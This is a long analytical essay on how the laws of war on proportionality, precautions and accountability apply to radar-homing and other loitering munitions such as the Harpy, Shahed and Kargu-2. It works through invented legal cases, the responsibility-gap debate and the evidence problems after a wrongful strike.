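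Staffing is a weaker excuse. Russia's goal for 2026 was up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day. If each flew for five hours with one person watching, they would need 5,000 hours of watching a day, or 625 people on eight-hour shifts. Watching only the last ten minutes of each flight would take about 170 hours, or about 21 people, if the drones arrived evenly through the day. They tend to arrive in waves, so Russia would need more people, but probably not an impossible number.

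A low price does not rule out a link, either, since Russia now fits mesh radios to all series of the Geran.

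## Can an attack be proportionate when no one sees the target?

An attack can be proportionate when no one sees the target if the people who launch the weapon know enough beforehand about every place where it might strike. They can realistically know this for a radar in an empty desert, but rarely for one that could switch on anywhere in a populated district. The law doesn't require an attacker to see the target, but it does require people to assess a particular object and the civilians around it. A Harpy's crew, however, launches the drone before anyone knows which radar it will hit.

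### The rules and whom they bind

The main written rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives, which for objects means those that make an effective contribution to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising the object must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A fire-control radar contributes by its nature, but an office block contributes only by its use, for instance while officers direct a brigade from it. If the attacker doubts whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing, they must presume that it is not.

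Article 51's rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two. Because the rule concerns expectations, an attack may have been lawful even if it unexpectedly killed ten civilians, or unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody.

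The precautions in Article 57 require planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to warn civilians if circumstances permit. The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

Many of the countries that make or use these drones are not parties to the treaty. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the reference article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Customary law, which develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it, still binds them. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists the rules that the International Committee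 of the Red Cross (ICRC) identified as customary, including the definition of a military objective, proportionality and the main precautions.

Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) conclude in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* that state practice establishes the proportionality rule in wars between states and in civil wars. France voted against Article 51 in the 1970s because it thought the rule's complexity would hamper defence against an invader, but later ratified the treaty without a reservation to that provision.

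The customary rules are slightly looser than the treaty in two ways. Under the treaty, an attacker "shall" cancel an attack that becomes unlawful, while the customary rule requires the attacker to do everything feasible to cancel it. The list of customary rules also contains no separate presumption that a doubtful building is civilian. A state outside the treaty therefore has a little more room to argue that it couldn't recall a drone without a datalink, or that an office block was probably a headquarters.

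### The timing problem

Proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and both depend on where and when the strike happens. A street may be empty at noon and full of schoolchildren at three. If planners launch a Harpy to protect an air raid at noon, destroying a radar at 12:05 may save a pilot. Destroying the same radar at six, with no further raid planned, achieves less but endangers the civilians beside it just as much.

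The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, since nobody can make the legal assessment afterwards. The people who activate it must therefore judge every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any point in its flight, and allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins.

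That disagreement affects the duty to cancel an attack. If launching a Harpy is like firing a shell, the attacker has no further decision to make after launch. If the attack lasts for the whole flight, planners who learn in the third hour that refugees have entered the area have a duty to stop it, though they may have no way to do so.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, disagrees with the ICRC's general view. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, accepts that the precautions in Article 57(2) are customary law but argues that they prescribe an analysis without requiring a human to carry it out at the moment of the strike. Jensen adds that some attacks, such as those with a missile or a round from a field gun, cannot be cancelled after launch.

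The comparison works for a shell, which lands within a minute or two, but is much less convincing for a drone that may search for nine hours. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the laws of war, advises that attackers can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. Jensen also writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using information from outside or from its own sensors. A Harpy without a datalink breaks off if the radar goes silent, but it can't detect refugees or receive a message about them. On a plain reading, it fails Jensen's test, though Jensen cites the Harpy NG as an existing autonomous weapon without objecting to it.

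The duty to choose suitable means applies to the decision to send a drone that nobody can recall. An attacker who argues that recall wasn't feasible would still have to explain why a version with a datalink, or a shorter flight, would not have been suitable.

### Judging a whole area in advance

A commander can try to solve the timing problem by judging proportionality for the entire patrol area before launch. The ICRC accepts this only under strict limits. The weapon should attack only objects whose legal status is unlikely to change before the strike, which in practice means objects that are military by nature. The area must be small enough, and the flight time short enough, for people to work through what might happen. They also have to understand how the seeker reacts to interference and deception. If the enemy uses decoy emitters, for example, planners need to consider what surrounds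 them, because the drone might hit a decoy beside a house for almost no military gain.

According to the ICRC, armed forces already observe limits like these for most autonomous weapons. They typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. The Harpy is designed to attack radars, and planners can send it to an area without civilians, but nobody can supervise the original version after launch.

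Under the ICRC's standard, every possible strike has to be lawful, so averaging the harm over the whole patrol area is not enough. Suppose the area contains 20 places where an enemy radar might stand, all equally likely. A strike would harm no civilians at 19 of them, but the last is beside a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill 20 people. The expected harm from launching one drone is therefore one death, which many commanders would accept in exchange for a fire-control radar. But if 20 deaths would be excessive, the launch fails the standard, because the drone might strike beside the flats.

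Averaging has some support in the treaty, which refers to the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", and artillery officers routinely accept small chances of a disaster. Some states also insist on weighing the military advantage of an attack as a whole. That could let a commander count a salvo's contribution to an air raid, but it wouldn't reduce the danger to the people in the flats. In this example, the planners can find the flats on a map and move the patrol area. It seems reasonable to average only over risks that planners can't identify and remove, such as a passing car.

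### Three invented cases

**A radar in the desert.** An enemy fire-control radar operates 30 km from the nearest village. A Harpy circles within 5 km of a fixed point near the radar and, we assume, can't detect a radar more than 20 km away. Unless it chases a moving radar, it can't reach the village. Planners have checked recent photographs for herders' camps and traffic. The radar is military by nature, and destroying it would protect aircraft about to fly past. This attack is probably lawful even though nobody watches it, because the planners can foresee nearly everything that could happen.

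Suppose the crew has driven the same radar into a town and parked it 30 metres from a block of flats with 60 residents. The radar is still a military objective. Article 58 requires defenders to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as feasible, and the defender may have broken this rule. Even then, Article 51 expressly keeps the attacker's own duties in force. Queguiner, writing in the ICRC's journal, also stresses that both sides must take precautions.

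Suppose the Harpy takes off at 2 p.m. with nine hours of fuel, and that 15 residents are at home when it arrives and 55 by 11 p.m. If a strike would kill or injure a fifth of those at home, it would cause 3 casualties in the afternoon and 11 by the end of the search. A reasonable commander might accept 3 casualties to protect a large air raid, but not 11. Since the planners don't know when the radar will transmit, they have to justify the higher figure or make the drone end its search earlier. If they still believe the radar is in the desert, they haven't made any judgment about the flats.

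According to *Principle of precautions*, from the CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre in Estonia, attackers must generally take more care when the risk to civilians is higher. Sending an unwatched Harpy here would be hard to defend if a camera-guided munition were available, because its operator could keep it circling until the radar drove away from the flats.

Suppose the target is a command post in an office block. A radar seeker is no use against it, so the attacker sends a Shahed-type drone to stored coordinates. Planners know the place and approximate time of impact, which removes much of the uncertainty of a Harpy's search. But the block is a military objective only because it is used as a command post. If the drone is launched at eight in the morning, when the officers are there, and takes five and a half hours to arrive, they may have left by half past one, when 200 civilian clerks are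 back from lunch. The block would then be a civilian object again. The planners might not have broken the law if they had checked everything they could, but they would need a good reason for relying on information that old.

An attack can also harm civilians outside the building. The ICRC argues that planners must count all indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, however distant or delayed. If the building houses the switchboard for ambulance calls, planners have to consider patients on the other side of the city.

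The same four changes affect the three cases quite differently:

| Change | Radar in the desert | Radar beside flats | Command post in an office block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller warhead | Matters little | Puts fewer residents in danger | May spare other floors, if the aim is good enough |
| Shorter time limit | Leaves less time for travellers to arrive | Can end the search before residents come home | Makes it less likely that the officers have left |
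| Tighter boundary | Keeps the village out of reach | Can exclude the town altogether | Matters little, because planners chose one building |
| Camera check over a working datalink | Shows whether anyone is near | Shows people outside, but not in their flats | Confirms the building, but not who is inside |

The benefit of a smaller warhead is easy to overestimate. The distance at which a blast reaches a given strength grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive. A 15 kg charge has an eighth as much explosive as a 120 kg charge, but its blast reaches half as far and covers a quarter of the area. Fragments can fly farther than the dangerous blast, and IAI hasn't published how far the Harpy's fragments travel. Some small munitions are also designed to affect a wide area. Bode and Watts note that the Turkish Kargu-2 can apparently carry a thermobaric warhead, which produces an especially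 long and hot blast.

### Civilian and dual-use radars

Airports, ships and weather services use radars too, and many of them transmit within the Harpy's published frequency range. Airport radars commonly operate just below 3 GHz and ships' navigation radars at around 3 or 9 GHz. Long-range air-traffic radars often operate between 1.2 and 1.4 GHz, below the original Harpy's range but within the Harpy NG's. The drone should ignore them all, because their signals don't match its target profile. This depends on the quality of the signal library and the seeker's ability to tell similar signals apart.

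Dual-use radars are harder to judge. An air-traffic radar that normally guides airliners might, during a war, also pass its data to an air-defence headquarters. That use may make it a military objective. If the data connection stops, it becomes an ordinary civilian radar again, but its signal doesn't change. No radar seeker can detect the difference, so an attacker who adds this radar to the target profile must have some other way of knowing, throughout the flight, how the enemy is using it.

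Even while a dual-use radar is helping the air force, an attacker has to consider the airliners that rely on it. Losing the radar could contribute to a collision, though this is much less likely if the government has already closed its airspace. The same concern can arise with a radar that is military by nature, since some air forces also direct civilian traffic. An attacker should leave dual-use radars out of a Harpy's target profile and, if attacking one is necessary, select that radar individually.

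### The people inside the radar vehicle

The ICRC would forbid autonomous weapons that target people directly but allow some that target military objects. The distinction depends on what triggers the strike, so a Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, counts as attacking objects. But radars usually have operators, and the warhead's fragments will hit them as well as the antenna. According to Pakistan, the drone that struck near Lahore in May 2025 wounded four soldiers. The missile that hit an American radar in 1991 killed a Marine.

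Most radar operators are combatants and so lawful targets, and the proportionality rule as written counts only civilians. A commander can attack a radar with ten soldiers around it without weighing their deaths against the radar's military value, but a civilian technician repairing it may have to be counted. Attackers must not target medical staff, or soldiers who are clearly surrendering or left defenceless by wounds. Lawyers dispute whether such soldiers count towards proportionality when they aren't the target.

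A Harpy can't recognise any of these people. If a crew raises a white flag but leaves the radar running, the drone will still dive.

There is still good reason to treat an attack on a radar differently from an attack triggered by people, because soldiers can move away from a radar but not from their own body heat or shape. Planners also don't need software to judge whether somebody is a fighter, a farmer or a wounded prisoner. But calling the weapon "anti-materiel" can make it easy to forget the crew. Planners who know that a crew is trying to surrender, or that medics are treating casualties beside a radar, shouldn't send a weapon that can't take this into account.

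### When the munition finds nothing

A Harpy that finds no radar comes down in the area its operators chose for it to destroy itself. If a battery launches all 54 of its drones and none finds a radar, 54 warheads explode or fall there. The published warhead weights range from 15 to 32 kg, so the total would be 0.8 to 1.7 tonnes. If one in twenty failed to explode, a rate assumed here for illustration, two or three live warheads would be left on the ground.

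Planners therefore need to choose the area where the drones destroy themselves as carefully as the area where they search. The sea may be suitable if there are no ships or boats, while farmland that is empty at night may be full of workers by morning. If planners give a Harpy NG a secondary target, they have to judge proportionality separately for that target.

Article 57 requires constant care for civilians in military operations generally, so it applies even if an attacker argues that a drone destroying itself isn't "attacking" anything. Jensen quotes two other lawyers, Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who conclude that an autonomous aircraft should not crash into civilian objects when its communications fail. By the same reasoning, a planned crash at the end of a search needs at least as much thought.

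Drones that the enemy shoots down raise a similar question. If planners expect defenders to stop eight drones out of ten, it would be odd to count only the civilians near the target. The planners can foresee that eight damaged drones will fall somewhere along the route, some with live warheads. The defender's decision to shoot contributes to that harm, but the attacker can still reduce it by routing the drones away from towns.

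### Do small warheads and long waits spare civilians?

There are good reasons to think such an attack can be proportionate. A small warhead endangers less of the surrounding area, and an operator who can wait doesn't have to strike while a bus is passing. Jensen argues that autonomous systems can stay longer and gather more information before an attack, and quotes another lawyer's point that machines don't become frightened or seek revenge.

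These arguments concern what the weapons could do, and Jensen offers no casualty figures. They also apply to some weapons better than others. Waiting gives a camera operator more information, but the information used to plan a Harpy strike gets older while the drone waits. A drone's lack of fear doesn't help it notice a child. Cameras have limits too. *Precision Air Warfare* notes that smoke from burning oil wells hindered visual identification during the 1991 Gulf War.

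In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024), who earlier published as Devitt, thinks such weapons could improve compliance with the law but worries that armed forces invest so little in the controls this would require. Conroy also points out that people deliberately planned some of the most shocking recent harm to civilians, using software that did exactly what they asked; a precise weapon doesn't protect civilians when someone has chosen to hit an apartment block.

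To test the claim, researchers would need to compare civilian casualties from similar attacks with different weapons, including casualties from drones that missed or crashed. None of the reports described here from the wars of 2020 to 2026 makes that comparison. The comparison would have to cover whole salvos, because ten drones with 15 kg charges carry 150 kg of explosive in total.

Cheap drones could also increase total harm while making each attack less harmful. Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, describes proportionality as an absolute ceiling on the civilian harm that an attacker may expect from an attack. The ceiling applies to each attack, and Article 51 sets no limit for a whole war. A thousand attacks with 0.1 expected civilian deaths each would kill about 100 civilians, twice as many as 50 attacks with one expected death each, even though every one of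 the thousand might be lawful.

### Does cheapness create a duty to use the more discriminating weapon?

The duty to minimise civilian harm applies even when the expected harm would not be excessive, as the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law of cyber warfare, makes clear. So even when a large bomb would be proportionate, a commander must use a smaller or better-controlled weapon if doing so is feasible and would achieve the same military aim with less danger to civilians.

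A low price makes it more feasible to use drones that let an operator see the target. An air force with four expensive guided missiles may reasonably save them for targets that nothing else can hit, but one with thousands of cheap camera-guided drones has a weaker excuse for holding them back. Even if a camera and datalink doubled the price of a $35,000 drone, the extra $35,000 would be small compared with the millions that a modern radar is worth.

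The cheapest weapon is often less discriminating. A drone that flies blindly to old coordinates may endanger more people than an expensive missile that a pilot fires after looking at the target. A more discriminating weapon also has to work in the circumstances. The Mini Harpy's camera would be valuable for attacking a radar beside flats, but the drone can't reach a target 150 km away, and heavy jamming might cut off its operator. The attacker may then have to wait or leave the radar alone. The duty in Article 57 concerns the choice of means for an attack, and it probably doesn't oblige a government to buy better weapons for the next war. Conroy considers investment in protecting civilians beyond the legal minimum necessary but difficult to achieve.

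Using expendable drones also removes a common excuse for not looking more closely at a target. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts, in the situation they were discussing, treated preserving one's own forces as relevant to which precautions are feasible, but not as part of the military advantage. A commander might reasonably refuse to send a pilot low over a missile battery to check for civilians. But losing a drone costs only money, and an attacker who can spare ten for a salvo can usually spare one to look at the target first. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, argues that exposing machines to danger can create more opportunities to save civilians.

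## Who answers for a wrongful strike?

If a radar-homing munition destroys the wrong radar, the officers who planned and ordered the launch are most likely to answer for it, because they chose what it would attack, where and for how long. Convicting them of a war crime would still be hard, because such a strike is usually a mistake and international criminal law is aimed mainly at people who meant to do wrong. Their state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. Whoever brings a case also has to prove what happened, and the weapon's explosion destroys much of the evidence.

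### An invented case: the airport radar

At 2 p.m. a battery launches a Harpy with no datalink to look for an enemy search radar. The planners have given it six hours and a target profile of 2.7 to 2.9 GHz and 700 to 1,100 pulses a second. At 5:40 the drone dives on a civilian airport's approach radar, whose signal fits the profile, and kills two technicians. The airport doesn't share radar data with the enemy's air force, so the radar is a civilian object.

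A criminal case would depend on what each person knew. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object in a war between states is a war crime. An honest belief that the radar was military is normally a defence. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, is generally not enough at the ICC, but the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. Carelessness is not enough under either standard.

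The soldier who launched the drone probably has the best defence. A prosecutor would have to show that the soldier knew the airport's signal might match the target profile, or at least suspected it and launched anyway. But someone else prepared the mission, and the soldier may never have seen the profile. The case would probably fail on that point unless the battery's messages included a warning about the airport.

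The commander who set the patrol area is easier to blame, because maps show airports. Keeping the area and the six hours looks reckless if the staff had warned that the profile could match an airport radar, but looks like reasonable trust in specialists if they had said it excluded civilian radars.

A prosecutor could also try command responsibility, which makes a commander liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about. But this requires a crime by a subordinate, and if everyone in the battery made an honest mistake, no one committed one. The drone isn't legally a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

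The analysts who wrote the target profile made the most important decision, and they are probably the hardest to convict. They may have widened the pulse range for a sensible reason, so that the drone would not miss a military radar whose crew had changed its settings. To prove a war crime, a prosecutor would need evidence that they knew the wider range included the airport's radar and expected the drone to attack it. If the range was wrong because of a typing error, military law can punish the carelessness as neglect of duty. Often no single person made the error, because one unit recorded the enemy's signals, a second chose the ranges and a third approved the file.

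Victims suing the maker would need to show a defect, such as a seeker that accepted signals outside the programmed ranges, or a known weakness that the company hid. In this case the seeker worked as programmed. American courts also protect a military contractor that followed government-approved specifications and warned the government of the dangers the contractor knew about. Victims would have trouble getting a court to examine any of these questions, since the test results are usually secret.

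To hold the state responsible, a claimant must show that the conduct was the state's own and that it breached an international obligation. The first is easy to show, because soldiers' acts count as their state's acts even when they exceed orders. To show a breach, the claimant could argue that the planners failed to take feasible precautions, without proving that anybody had a guilty mind. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake still breaches the ban on attacking civilian objects if the planners took every feasible precaution.

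The International Court of Justice can hear a claim, however strong, only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. States sometimes pay compensation without a ruling. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. Iran sued, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without accepting legal liability.

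### Sparrow's argument

All of these problems could arise with an ordinary missile. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) argued that autonomous weapons create another, because nobody could fairly be blamed for what they choose to do. He imagines an aircraft run by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. The bombing would be a war crime if a pilot had done it, which raises the question of whom a court should try.

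Sparrow starts from the principle that in a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death. Otherwise, he writes, we treat enemies "like vermin", and families can't find out who decided to kill their relatives and why. Courts also can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute.

He then rules out the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong target. They are also not to blame if the machine learns from experience and does something they could not predict, just as parents are not to blame for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the machine, as an artillery officer does by firing a shell that may land off target. But the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. Punishing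 the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be blamed. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the punishment.

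The Harpy is not a weapon of this kind, because it has no reasons for attacking the airport and learns nothing during its flight. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray, so the officer who fires them remains responsible. One of his examples is LOCAAS, an American design meant to search 33 square miles (about 85 km²) for targets such as missile launchers. But a Harpy searching a long strip of country could cover more than a hundred times that area.

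Sparrow's objection to anti-personnel mines, in the same paper, fits the Harpy better. Part of his objection is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies, so it is "mere accident" which civilians are killed. A crew that sends a Harpy over a large area it knows little about similarly leaves the choice of victim to chance. The difference is that the crew could have studied a smaller area first, and it can be blamed for not doing so.

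### Which replies work?

The simplest reply is to blame people for the decision to launch, whatever target the machine then chose. We blame a driver for speeding past a school even though the driver did not choose which child ran into the road. This works well for a radar-homing weapon with a narrow target profile, because the planners can list the radars that might match, check where they are and work out what a mistake would do. If they skip these checks, they are clearly at fault. If they do them properly and a rare malfunction still causes a death, it is an accident. Sparrow allows for accidents, but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to hold responsible.

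The reply gets weaker as the target profile gets broader, because the planners can foresee less. It must also cover small risks that many people share. Suppose each mission has a 1% chance of ending in a strike on a civilian radar. A battery commander who orders one launch can reasonably call such a strike unlikely. A general who approves 200 launches should expect about two, and the chance of at least one is 87%. The general is therefore more responsible than any one battery commander for the weapon's predictable errors, though neither intended to hit this airport.

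The paper *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's picture altogether. It argues that a machine cannot coherently be said to make genuine decisions without being responsible for them, and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Sparrow has since added a separate objection, that these weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that the same is true of accepted weapons. That seems right about the Harpy, at least compared with artillery, whose crews rarely know anything about the people they are shelling.

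Military lawyers tend to hold the commander responsible. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu argues that there is no accountability gap, because commanders always answer for the weapons they use, even unsupervised ones. He says they can meet their obligations by restricting where and when a weapon operates alone. This describes a Harpy commander's duties well, but it doesn't mean a court could convict the commander in the airport case. Command responsibility in the strict sense requires a crime by a subordinate, and no subordinate committed one. Nasu adds that using a weapon while knowing it can't spare the wounded or those surrendering may amount to an order to give no quarter, which would be the commander's own crime.

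Holding the state responsible avoids the search for a guilty person and is the best way to get the technicians' families paid. It does less to address Sparrow's worry, because the families can receive money from a finance ministry without learning who made the decision. It can also make the officers less careful if they never bear any of the cost.

The last reply is to have someone accept responsibility in writing before the launch. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", by which a person of high standing agrees to answer for whatever the machines do. Consent makes it somewhat fairer to blame that person, and a minister who had signed might insist on better testing. But a criminal court can't convict someone of a crime they didn't commit just because they volunteered to take the blame, so the signature would support little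 more than a resignation or a payment.

Signed instructions setting out what the weapon may do are more useful. Devitt, who proposed these "advance control directives", holds that people are blameworthy only if they acted freely, had the knowledge to decide and could reasonably foresee the result. A directive can provide evidence of that knowledge and foresight. A commander who signed a page listing the airport's radar as a possible false match can't plead ignorance. This works for the Harpy because its profile is short enough for a person to read and understand. It works less well for software that recognises objects in camera images, because its designers can't list everything it might mistake for a tank. Devitt accepts that a directive may not explain unexpected behaviour, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

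### What the explosion destroys

When a bomber crew hits the wrong building, investigators can question the pilot and examine the aircraft's recorders. A Harpy destroys its seeker and memory when it hits the target, and without a datalink it transmits nothing beforehand. The launch crew may know only that the drone took off and didn't return, and might not know whether it hit a radar or destroyed itself at the end of its search.

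A camera-guided munition leaves more evidence, because the ground station can record its video. But if jamming cuts the link during the dive, the recording stops before impact. The armed force under suspicion also holds the only copy, and a file could be missing because the link failed, nobody pressed record or somebody deleted it.

The wreckage may not show who launched the drone. In 2026, Iran and the United States flew drones of nearly the same design against each other, since the American LUCAS is a copy of the Iranian Shahed-136. A witness who saw a delta wing and heard a propeller could have seen either. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese Harpys and Taiwan's similar-looking Chien Hsiangs might cross the same coast. If a drone hit an airport, either side could blame the other and might sincerely believe it.

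A drone's parts are better evidence of its origin than its shape. The possible Starlink antenna on the LUCAS in OSMP would help to distinguish it from a Shahed, though the database still labels its identifications "tentative". Serial numbers are stronger evidence if the manufacturer or the buyer will say where the numbered part went. An American-made chip is weak evidence that a drone is American, because Iran also builds its drones with Western electronics.

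Besides looking for a radio receiver, investigators can check a recovered drone for a chip designed for artificial intelligence. Lawfare treats the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that the drone could not operate autonomously, though finding one proves nothing by itself. For a Harpy, this test would wrongly suggest that the drone could not operate autonomously. The Harpy matches radar pulses against a stored list, which engineers were able to do in the 1980s and which doesn't require such a chip.

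### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim about an autonomous strike rests on little evidence. It concerns the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM that explodes near its target. In a report published by the United Nations (2021), a panel of experts wrote that after Libya's internationally recognised government launched an offensive in March 2020, drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers and supply convoys loyal to the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among these drones, called it a lethal autonomous weapon, and wrote that such weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

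The claim takes up a few sentences in a 548-page document. The panel gave no date, place or victim for any autonomous strike. It mentioned remotely piloted aircraft and other loitering munitions in the same sentence, so a reader can't tell which weapon attacked whom. Even if the weapon didn't require a connection to its operator, it may have had one at the time.

The sourcing is just as unclear. A footnote to the whole section lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social-media commentary. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* traced the claim to a single confidential source, but the footnote citing one follows a different sentence, about jamming, and may or may not cover the Kargu-2.

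Commentators then made the claim stronger. An article reprinted in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* rightly notes that the panel never stated outright that unsupervised drones had killed people. But the same article quotes the panel as writing that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", when the panel used those words about the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) opens with a drone that "autonomously attacked soldiers", then quotes its expert, Zak Kallenborn, as saying that nobody knows whether this happened.

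Statements by the manufacturer, STM, don't settle it either. Bode and Watts found that STM had advertised the Kargu-2 as having autonomous and manual modes. In a 2018 video, STM said the drone could "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", which would mean that a person chose the location, but the video also appeared to show the drone detecting a pickup truck by itself. After the UN report drew attention, STM stopped calling the weapon autonomous, and its chief executive said it could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only the wording, not the drone. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the claim and said Turkish forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order.

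UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* treats boasts and denials of this kind as about equally credible. Witnesses couldn't have helped much, because an autonomous drone looks like any other. Even a working datalink would not have settled the argument, because Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is too loose to make a practical difference.

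The panel could establish much more when it had physical evidence and witnesses. It found that the cargo ship *Bana* had carried weapons to Tripoli. The evidence was crew testimony, photographs of howitzers on board, a fuel receipt from the port and gaps in the ship's tracking signal. The panel's job was to investigate breaches of an arms embargo, and sending the Kargu-2 to Libya was a breach however the drone chose its targets. Turkey gave the panel little or no information about its arms shipments. The experts had neither the means nor much reason to find out who, if anyone, had approved each attack.

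Two other Libyan attacks in the same report show how fragments can help identify a weapon. After an air strike on Tripoli's military academy in January 2020, engineers from the government's side identified a Chinese-made, laser-guided Blue Arrow 7 missile from its fragments. For an attack that killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir that June, the panel had only images, which were too coarse to show the type or origin of the weapons.

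### Records that would help

In the airport case, investigators would need several records, which different people hold:

| Question | Best evidence | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| What could the drone attack, and where? | Mission file with the target profile and patrol area | The attacker |
| Who approved this, and what did they know? | Signed launch order, warnings and legal advice | The attacker |
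| Which signal did it follow? | Seeker log | Nobody, unless the log survived or the drone transmitted it |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | Datalink log, or a receiver in the wreckage | The attacker, or whoever controls the site |
| Who launched it? | Serial numbers and distinctive parts | Whoever controls the site |
| Was the radar purely civilian that day? | The airport's data connections and transmission log | The defender |

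Such records would need little storage. If the drone saved 100 bytes every second, enough for its position and the signal it was following, nine hours would fill about 3.2 megabytes. Preserving the data through the explosion is harder. A version with a datalink could transmit the last few entries just before it dives, at some risk of revealing itself. For other versions, designers could armour the memory chip.

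Devitt suggests that an autonomous vessel's logbook could condense uneventful hours and highlight changes such as a lost sensor. A Harpy's log could highlight every signal that nearly matched the target profile, which would also show whether the profile's ranges were too wide.

The attacker could also prove later that nobody had altered the mission file. Before launch, the armed force would calculate the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character, and deposit it with an outside body. The code doesn't reveal what is in the file.

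Because these munitions are mass-produced, thousands of identical ones may still be in storage for investigators to test. Engineers could load the same mission file into an unused Harpy, play it a recording of the airport's signal and see whether it identifies the signal as a target. This test is easier with a radar seeker than with a camera, because a radar signal is simpler to reproduce than the light, smoke and traffic at the time of a strike. The result would be reliable only if the unused drone had the same software and its seeker was in similar condition.

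Getting the findings published is harder than any of this. On 1 March 2026, a drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Nine months later, Deccan Chronicle's *Iranian Drone Evaded Defences in Kuwait Strike That Killed 6 US Soldiers* (2026) reported that US Army investigators had identified it as an Iranian Shahed and raised questions about how prepared the outpost was. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait*, the Army would not share technical details of how the drone got past the defences. It withheld them even though the victims were its own soldiers and it had every reason to find out what had happened.

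A force that had hit a foreign airport would have less reason to investigate and more to hide. It could also argue, correctly, that publishing the target profile would show enemy crews how to change their signals to avoid later Harpy strikes. But it could still show the profile confidentially to a judge or a neutral inspector, and publish who approved the launch and what they had been told about the airport.

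## Which rules apply now, and what would the proposed ones change?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war, including the rules on proportionality and precautions, applies to a Harpy as it does to an artillery shell. Some states must also review new weapons before using them. When the parties to a UN weapons convention met in Geneva in November 2026, they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. They will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text that may not be legally binding.

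### Reviewing a weapon before using it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty applies to buyers as well as developers. China joined the treaty in 1983, so it should have reviewed the Harpys it bought in 1994. Russia and Ukraine are also parties. States outside the treaty, including Israel, India and the United States, have no such duty under it, but the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. No state has to publish its reviews.

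A Harpy would probably pass a legal review. A weapon is unlawful in all circumstances if nobody can direct it at a military objective or limit its effects, but a crew can do both with a Harpy over a desert or an empty stretch of sea. The reviewers could attach conditions, such as a maximum search time, but planners would still decide on each launch.

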